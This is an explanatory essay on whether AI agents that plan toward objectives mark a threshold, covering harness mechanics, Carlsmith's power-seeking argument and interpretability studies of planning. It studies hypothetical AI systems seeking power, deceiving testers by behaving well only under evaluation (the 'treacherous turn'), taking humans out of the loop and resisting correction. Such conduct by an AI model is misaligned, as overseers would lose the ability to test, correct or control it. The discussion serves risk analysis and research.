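# AI systems that plan and combine abilities toward an objective, and whether they mark a threshold

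## The claim that planning AI marks a turning point

Some AI systems perform one kind of task, such as translating text or recognising faces. Others receive a goal, plan steps toward it and carry them out, using whatever abilities the steps require. Since the 2000s, some researchers have argued that capable planning systems will change both what AI can do and how it can go wrong.

A company might use one AI system to translate a contract from German into English. Any mistakes are translation mistakes, which a bilingual lawyer can find by comparing the two documents. The same company might tell another system to win a particular client. That system looks up the client's business, finds that its contract with a rival supplier ends in the spring, and drafts an offer. When the client complains about the price, the system proposes a smaller first order at a lower price. Nobody gave it those steps.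 Its mistakes may not look like mistakes, because an action that harms the company can still help win the client. For example, the system might promise a delivery date the company cannot meet.

The translator is a *narrow system*, meaning that it performs one kind of task and does not choose among different means to a wider end. The other system's *objective* is the criteria it uses to rank outcomes when it selects actions (here, roughly, a signature ranks above a refusal). Its *world model* is its internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes, for instance that a lower price makes a signature more likely. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the system selects because its world model predicts a result that ranks highly under its objective.

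A system's objective in that sense need not be the one its builders had in mind. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes the "design objectives" for which people build or select a system from the system's own goals. An insect can serve its colony through evolved instincts without having the goal of serving it. A sales system could instead have a goal slightly different from the one intended. If its training rewarded signatures, it might pursue those even though its builders wanted worthwhile business.

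The *threshold claim* is that AI systems become different in kind, or in the care they need, once they plan and combine abilities well enough. People have meant different things by it.

### How a language-model agent works

The question now mostly concerns *language-model agents*, in which a language model runs in a loop with tools and memory. The model acts, receives the result and acts again.

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it can write an email but can't send one. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Frontier Radar #1*, a survey of agents in early 2026 by the technology news site The Decoder, describes the cycle that almost all of them share. The user states a task, and the harness builds a prompt from the standing rules, the user's instructions and the record of what has happened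 so far. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as search the web or open a file. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the record and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a final answer.

In the client example, one turn of the loop might be a web search, another a look at the price list, and another an email. The client's complaint about the price is added to the record as text. Mechanically, "revising its approach" requires only that the model's next output depend on this updated record. Ordinary business automation also runs through many steps, but a person fixes the sequence beforehand, and it breaks when something unforeseen happens. An agent works out the sequence itself. Agents are also less predictable, which is why companies often wrap them in conventional automation,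 as The Decoder notes.

The record grows with every tool call, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*). Without countermeasures, an agent starts to lose early decisions, contradict itself and abandon work midway. Harnesses therefore summarize old material, which risks dropping something important, and keep notes in files. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts a long job by creating a progress file. Later sessions have no memory of earlier ones, so they use the file to continue the work. The harness also sets limits, such as which folders the agent may write to, whether it may access the internet and when a person must approve a step. Reports that "the model" succeeded or failed at something are therefore usually about the model and harness together.

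Then there is training. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, sort the ways in which models come to use tools into prompting, supervised learning and reward-driven learning. It is the reward-driven kind that bears most on planning. In reinforcement learning a model tries things, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers long applied this to language models one response at a time. The newer practice, as *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is to score the whole run, or *trajectory*. Suppose a run has T steps and step t earns the reward r_t. Training on single responses pushes each r_t up separately. Training on trajectories pushes up the total,

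R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

This leaves out the discount that many methods apply to later rewards. In many tasks, every reward except the last is zero, because it is only possible to check at the end whether the program runs or the client signed. A step that earns nothing itself, such as reading a dull document or saving a note, then becomes more likely if the runs that contain it tend to end well.

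Agentic reinforcement learning encourages behaviour that serves later steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) goes further and includes planning in its definition of the method, as one of the abilities that such training gives a model. A definition cannot establish that a trained model plans, because the model might get the same scores from many habits that happen to work. Only experiments can distinguish planning from such habits.

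### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known version of the threshold claim. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He has since moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, a decision he discusses in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The paper is about systems that have three properties at once.

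- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It draws on a world model to form plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its world model is good enough to represent what gaining or losing power would bring, and it uses that model in planning.

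Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an *APS system* (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system can have one of these properties without the others. He counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a planner, but it models only the game board. The standard is lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, since an APS system may excel at one dangerous task and be poor at most others. It may also consist of many smaller programs, none of which has all three properties. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

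His argument that APS systems could cause a catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. Each credence is his subjective probability that a premise is true, given that the premises above it are true. The last column gives the running product of the credences.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
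| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

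This is how he reached the estimate of about 5% that he published in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He asks readers not to put too much weight on any of these numbers, with good reason. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the same six inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Planning matters at two points in the argument. Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80% mostly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks that people want to hand over. Most of the other 20% is the chance that collections of specialised systems will do well enough. The premises about power-seeking rely on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final objectives favour the same intermediate aims, such as resources and continued operation. Carlsmith chose his definition of planning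 with that thesis in mind. If a system doesn't select its actions for their results, the usefulness of power is no reason to expect the system to seek it.

### Three versions of the threshold claim

One version of the claim is that abilities become far more useful when they are combined toward a goal. One program can write letters and another can research a potential client, but winning the client also requires deciding what to look up, what to write and what to do about the reply. Until recently, a person always made those decisions. Carlsmith argues that a great many things people care about require this kind of planning, from selling a product to running an experiment or reaching a military goal, and that systems unable to choose actions by their likely results could do only a restricted part of this work. He adds that it helps to have a single personal assistant instead of separate ones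 for email, scheduling, travel and research. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that companies were shifting toward generalist systems that act and pursue goals on their own, and that growing capability and autonomy might soon "massively amplify AI's impact".

Someone could accept all of that and still think agents are perfectly safe. The version of the claim that frightens people is about *adversarial failure*, in which a capable planner has an objective its designers did not want and can plan around their attempts to correct it. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear waste, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to stay where it is. Adversarial failure also differs from incompetence. A trading program that is trying to make money and misjudges a share has failed at the right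 objective. Carlsmith compares that kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and the adversarial kind to an employee stealing from the company. Greater skill would fix failures of incompetence but make adversarial ones worse.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the conflict would come from an agent's incentives. If an advanced agent has the objective of maximising its reward, and humans at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it has the opportunity. They hold that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive, however they were trained. But an agent with an incentive to do something won't necessarily do it, and Carlsmith later thought he had moved too casually from one to the other. In a February 2025 essay, he wrote that his earlier work had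 left instrumental convergence too amorphous. Even if power would be of some use to a system, seeking it has to be better than the system's best alternative, given the chance and consequences of failure and whatever the system would have to do along the way.

The third version concerns testing. Engineers usually find out whether something is safe by testing it, which works because a bridge, for example, carries loads the same way whether or not it is being inspected. A strategically aware system with a bad objective might behave well during a test because passing would help it achieve that objective. To do so, it would need what researchers now call *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that a test is under way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the change in behaviour that could follow.

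Proponents of this version differ in how strongly they hold it. Carlsmith says that sufficiently sophisticated systems could in principle behave this way, and he expects default forms of testing to reveal many problems as long as no system is successfully deceiving its testers. Cohen and colleagues think that tests of sufficiently capable long-term planners are unlikely to uncover the danger. They conclude that governments should forbid developers to build such systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their argument depends on the adversarial version being right, because a system with no reason to resist correction also has no reason to deceive its testers.

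### From hypothetical machines to products

These ideas predate the systems they are now applied to. Among earlier statements of the worry, Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's work of 2008 and Bostrom's book of 2014, both of which dealt with hypothetical machines much more intelligent than people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces instrumental convergence to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, and notes that power has little explicit role in either; later writers made it central. Ngo restated the case in 2020 with machine learning in mind. He divided agency into six abilities, including planning, and argued that greater intelligence alone would not produce them and that training would have to select for them. Carlsmith's report followed in 2021, when he judged that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By February 2025,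 Carlsmith thought that existing agents already met many of the conditions on agency and motivation that he considers necessary for an AI to go rogue. Developers were by then training their main models to act as agents. The Decoder describes GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025, as writing plans in their reasoning traces (the working text that comes before an answer), following them and adapting them as they go. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o3 model analysed an image by searching the web, writing code to enlarge part of the picture and searching again before answering, though no person had laid out those steps. Writing a plan is not enough for agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, because a model can write a business plan on request without using it to choose its own actions.

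## What counts as planning toward an objective

Carlsmith's central example is ordinary human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. In his account, a planner has a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, and it uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. A weather simulation represents causes and effects but isn't a planner, because it doesn't choose anything. A plant that grows toward a window isn't a planner either, because it has no model of what the light will do, even though growing that way is good for it.

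Carlsmith sets aside the dispute over whether even humans work like this inside. Humans do something close enough to it that we can often predict them by asking what they want and how they expect to get it, and he holds AI systems to the same standard. He doesn't require any particular algorithm. All complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps, even planning a trip, which seems unlike a reflex such as pulling a hand off a hot stove. Finding such steps inside a machine therefore wouldn't settle whether it plans.

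He also doesn't require much of what people associate with agents. A planner need not have an explicit objective function (a formula that scores every outcome), or be usefully described as maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Its objectives can be messy and short-term, and they can change from one situation to the next. It doesn't have to plan all the time or keep learning after training. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and so may one made of many parts that don't plan individually. The class is therefore very large, and most of its members are harmless. Whether a system is dangerous depends on its other properties, so he also includes advanced capability and strategic awareness in his argument.

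### Thermostats, games and cars

A thermostat closes a switch when the room falls below a set temperature. If an electrician mistakenly connects the switch to an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep it closed as the room gets colder, because nothing inside the thermostat represents what the switch does. A planner whose world model included the new wiring would leave the switch open. Carlsmith therefore does not count thermostats as planners, and also excludes balls rolling downhill and forest fires. Some definitions of agency include fires because fires reliably bring about the same kind of result.

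MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learns a model of a game such as chess, Go or an Atari video game and uses it to choose moves. It passes the test easily, and as far as Carlsmith understands them, so do various self-driving cars, which combine route planning on a rather sparse map with short-range predictions of what will happen on the road. He doubts that they have strategic awareness, since neither kind of model could be used to answer a question like "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off".

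AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, is harder to classify. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, as we would expect if it worked out consequences far in advance. But a network might also play this way by learning which move suits which kind of position, without representing the move's consequences. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar plans.

### Writing a plan and using one

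Carlsmith counts a chess program as a planner, but not a text predictor that writes a sensible business plan on request.

A system plans toward an objective when it selects its own actions for their expected effect on that objective. When a language model writes a plan for a bakery, the actions it selects are words. The plan might recommend a market stall to find out whether the bread sells, and this might be excellent advice. But a text predictor produces the recommendation because business plans tend to contain such sentences, not because of how it would affect the bakery.

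Suppose someone puts the same model in a harness with email and a bank account and tells it to open the bakery. The model writes the plan in its notes, books the market stall, finds that rye bread sells badly and changes its flour order. The plan seems to guide these actions, but the model might have done the same things without it. One way to find out is to edit the notes, replacing the market stall with an online shop. If the model then starts building a website, it is using the plan. If it books the stall anyway, something else is determining what it does.

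A system can also plan without writing out a plan. Carlsmith allows that a model trained only to predict text might do something like planning as it generates its output, and he points out that the output might not show it. To find out whether a model plans this way, researchers have to run experiments on the model itself.

### What looking ahead is worth

The value of planning depends on the quality of the world model. For example, a sales agent might have two options. Option A is to sell a client a small order, which pays 4 now and 2 later. Option B is to spend the time preparing a larger contract, which pays nothing now and later pays either 10, with probability 0.8, or nothing if the client declines.

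A one-step chooser compares only the immediate payments, 4 for A and 0 for B, so it takes A and ends up with 6 in total. A two-step planner compares the totals, which are 6 for A and 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average for B, so it takes B and gets 2 more on average.

But the 0.8 comes from the planner's world model, and the true probability may be different. If it is p, B is worth 10p on average, so B beats A only if p is above 0.6. The table gives the average result for different values of p.

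| True probability that B pays | One-step chooser (takes A) | Planner that assumes 0.8 (takes B) | Planner that knows the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Looking ahead never makes a planner do worse if its model is accurate, but it can be worse than not looking ahead at all if the model is bad. An error in the model matters only when the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 0.6. A planner that assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.65 still makes the right choice.

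Long plans are more sensitive to errors in estimated probabilities. Suppose the large contract requires ten steps, and the planner estimates that each has a 98% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is then 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, and B looks like the better option. If the true chance for each step is 94%, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.54, and A is better. An error of four percentage points per step, which would hardly matter in a single decision, reverses the choice.

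Taking B doesn't prove that a system plans, since training that rewards the total could also make B a habit. Changing the payoff can distinguish the two. A planner that learns the large contract has shrunk from 10 to 5 should switch to A at once, because B is now worth only 4. A system acting from habit would keep choosing B until further training changed the habit.

### Objectives that end and objectives that don't

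In the example, the agent's interest in the client could end with the second payment. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner even if its planning is *episodic*, meaning it has an objective only once someone gives it a task. A chess program, for example, plans to win the current game but isn't working toward anything between games. A system would count even if it planned before taking only a single action.

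An *open-ended* objective has no finishing point. "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" is complete when the ticket arrives, but "keep our sales growing" never is. Whether an objective is open-ended doesn't depend on how many steps it takes. A long engineering job can have a definite end, while an agent with a standing instruction to keep a client happy may do only one small thing a week. If the harness restarts a model every morning with yesterday's notes and the same instruction, the combined system may pursue an open-ended objective even though each session is short.

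### Ngo's six traits

Carlsmith's definition is binary, though he thinks similarity to human planning comes in degrees. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo treats agency itself as a matter of degree and splits goal-directedness into six traits, each of which a system can have more or less of.

| Trait | What the system does | How a system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A sophisticated model of physics that doesn't include itself |
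| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answerer that only considers plans of one fixed form |
| Consequentialism | Decides between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who follows a moral rule whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that responds only to small, local events |
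| Coherence | Works as a whole toward the plan it judges best | A group of AIs whose members compete with one another |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent that carries out a plan made by a group but can't rethink it alone |

Ngo gives a satellite navigator as an example of a system with a little of this. He considers it consequentialist to a limited extent because it sends drivers around congestion, and thinks it may have some of the other traits slightly. A simple navigator compares many routes by arrival time and recalculates when the driver misses a turn, so it has some planning and some flexibility. But it doesn't plan for anything beyond the current trip, and it may not account for its own effect on traffic. In that case, if it causes a jam by sending thousands of drivers down the same side street, it will route the next drivers around that jam as it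 would any other.

Planning and consequentialism correspond roughly to the two parts of Carlsmith's test. Self-awareness and scale are closer to what he calls strategic awareness, since a system that doesn't represent itself can't work out what would happen if someone switched it off. The two accounts differ most on coherence. Carlsmith allows objectives that vary with circumstances, while Ngo treats a system whose goals conflict or keep changing as less of an agent. Ngo doesn't claim that his list is complete or precise. It mainly shows that "agent" can describe very different machines, and that a system could improve greatly in one of these respects without changing in the others.

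### Prediction or inner structure

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from the 1970s onward that we should not look inside a system to decide whether it has beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out its best move, rather than by tracing its circuits. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. In his view, if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires lets us reliably predict a wide variety of its behaviour, then it has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

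This seems to let in too much. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies it to a thermostat, which would turn on the heating because it notices that the room is colder than 65 degrees, prefers 65, and believes that closing the switch will warm the room. Bennett's remedy is a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Saying that it is looking for food shows what these behaviours have in common, which a physiological description probably would not. For the thermostat, talk of wanting adds nothing, because a single mechanism already explains everything it does. MuZero does well on Bennett's condition, because its moves differ from one position to the next but are united by helping it win.

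The rival view holds that agency requires certain structures inside the system. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a strict version, which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. Carlsmith framed his own definition partly in response. Ngo found the strict version promising but had trouble with "explicitly represented", since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He was also dissatisfied with Dennett's intentional stance. It works when we already know roughly what a system is likely to want, as we do with people and chess programs, but we may have no idea what a huge neural network is likely to want.

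The two views lead to different conclusions when systems behave alike but differ inside. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of philosophy course notes, describes three such systems. Mary is a person, Ruth is a copy of Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but produces the same behaviour. If we can predict all three from the same beliefs and desires, these need not correspond to any shared pattern of activity in their heads. Dennett would say that all three are equally agents. That may not satisfy someone who wants to predict what Sally will do in circumstances that none of them has yet faced.

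This worry came up in the comments on *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One reader accepted Dennett's view as an account of the human concept of agency but thought arguments about AI risk needed something more, such as details of the mechanism or of what kinds of system training tends to produce. Another replied that we could also require the predictions to hold in new situations, but that to make such predictions we would want a description that follows the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. The second reader thus conceded a lot to those who think the mechanism matters. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard sounds like Dennett's view because it is about prediction, but he leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, even though anyone can watch its strategies. For him, the remaining question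 is what AlphaStar represents.

### The theorem about world models

Even if a machine acts completely at random, an observer can invent beliefs and preferences that would justify its choices, so it is easy to credit a system with knowledge it doesn't have. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this point in *General agents contain world models* (2025), but they also prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover an accurate model of its environment from the agent's choices alone. Their result goes against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 idea that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and reacting, without internal representations.

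The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole current state, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. That condition often fails in real life, where some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

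A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete a repair step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals in any one list. For every goal up to depth n, an agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

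The proof can be illustrated with a robot whose lever starts a machine with probability 0.8. An observer who wants to learn this number from the robot's choices asks for ten pulls of the lever and lets the robot bet on the result. With its first action, the robot must commit to the machine starting either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 7, "more than seven" is the better bet, with a 68% chance of being right, but when r is 8, "at most eight" is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal robot switches sides when r reaches 8. If the lever worked half the time, the robot would switch at 5. The observer can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point without seeing the lever pulled. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

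An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues bound the error as follows, where P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state and P̂ is the observer's estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.06 if it can handle depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 0.5, the error at depth 101 is still at most 0.08. But if the lever worked only once in a hundred pulls, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. Such an agent need not have learned that the lever ever works. This matters for safety because many of the outcomes that people most want an agent to predict are rare.

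The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the next step. In a separate proof, Richens and colleagues show that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about how likely any particular transition is. To reach a target state in one step, it only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, and it makes the same choice whether two levers work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Similarly, the one-step sales agent only has to compare 4 with 0, so its choice does not depend on the chance of winning the large contract.

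The theorem assumes an agent that is reliably good at every goal up to a large depth, and no real agent is. The proof uses only n of these goals, but they are peculiar ones. Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a world of 20 states is much simpler than an office or the internet.

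In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against starting from the assumption of general competence. They consider suboptimal agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal, not the earlier history. For any such agent and any failure rate below 1, they prove that the agent does worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose checking individual transitions instead. In an online purchase, success may depend on logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the form, while errors about the rest of the website do no harm. The sales agent's harmless error, 0.8 instead of 0.65, was of this kind. If the agent does well at goals that isolate one transition, the possible error for that transition shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. For the lever, at depth 11 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.07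 instead of 0.19. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only certify that an agent knows something the people checking it already know.

None of this proves that capable agents plan. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the best action for every possible history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract the lever's probability from it. But an agent using the table would only look up entries, because whoever compiled it had already done the planning. The theorem can also miss an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly, since its poor choices could hide what it knows.

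The goals in the proof also require less foresight than their depth suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after the first action an optimal agent can move at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually get back to the lever often enough. It reasons only at the start, when it works out which bet is more likely to win. He adds that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick.

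## Whether present models plan

An observer can sometimes work out an agent's world model from its choices, but can't tell from them whether the agent uses that model to plan. Some researchers have therefore examined what happens inside networks as they choose moves or words, while others have given models problems that seem to require a plan. The two methods can give different results, because a system might plan well but fail for lack of information, or solve a puzzle by remembering the answer.

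### How to find a plan inside a network

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. In a language model, every *token* (a word or part of a word) has its own list at each layer. To find out whether the activations contain a certain piece of information, researchers train a *linear probe*. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score,

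score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe's guess is the answer with the highest score. If it guesses well on new examples, and much better than a probe that gets only the network's input, the activations contain the information.

Even if a probe can predict a network's later output from its activations, the network might not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

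Researchers test whether a network uses a plan represented in its activations by changing those activations partway through a run. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In *steering*, they add a list of numbers representing a different plan to the activations. If the network then follows the new plan, the activations were guiding its behavior. Editing the bakery agent's notes would be the same experiment, except that the notes are in English.

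### Chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, so it had to pick each move in a single pass. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

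The researchers wanted positions where simple rules of thumb would fail, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the square h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

The chess network's choice of first move depended on information about a later move. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square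 of the first move, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the puzzles were chosen to bring it out. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play, though this varied a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned preferences can override look-ahead in deciding the move.

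In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found something closer to a complete plan in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, and learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps.

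The team trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and when a route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one. The routes also improved when the team made the player stand still for five steps before moving.

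The team then built levels with a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short one. The team added the activations for "never" to squares on the short route, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the routes were for the player, depending on the layer changed, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. Random changes of similar size produced the same result in 4% to 34% of cases.

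The network clearly forms routes and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the arrows change. A similar experiment could help settle whether AlphaStar plans, a question Carlsmith left open. Bush and colleagues don't claim that networks in general learn to plan, and a Sokoban board is a very small environment.

### Rhymes

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write most of a line of verse before looking for a rhyme. It could also choose the rhyme first and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested which happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

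The team had trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal computations using 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. The team also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It changed the earlier words to fit. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

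This is the best-known evidence of planning inside a commercial language model, but it comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Haiku is a closed model.

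Later studies of models that anyone can download have had mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen separate *forward planning*, in which a model settles on a later word in advance, from *backward planning*, in which it also chooses the words in between to lead up to that word. In their first, very simple case, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs "an" if it is about to say "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the wrong ones.

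The same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. They usually retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line when they were near the end of the second. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

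Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. They then used patching, which replaces the activations at the line break, to test whether the models used that information. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases (with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%, since there were only five pairs of prompts). In every other model the effect was close to zero, because the model kept relying on the last word of the first line. Llama-3.1-70B had the rhyme available at the line break but didn't use it there, so probes alone would have given the false impression that it was planning.

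Maar and colleagues are more optimistic. They steered 23 models, some with only a billion parameters, and concluded that this kind of planning is universal. But they often steered at the last word of the first line, which would also affect a model that doesn't plan and only looks back for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. Their other test is more convincing. They took second lines the models had written, removed the final word of each, and had the models complete them without the first line. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had been leading toward that rhyme.

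The studies show that open models plan a few words ahead in some cases, and that larger models do it more. None of the studies examined the most capable models of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan, because it always supplies the correct next word, even if the model's own choice would have left it with no good way to continue. A model trained by reinforcement has to continue from its own earlier words, so it may have more reason to plan. If so, the agents described earlier, which were trained on whole runs, should plan more than these models, but the studies did not test this.

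### Puzzles and recall

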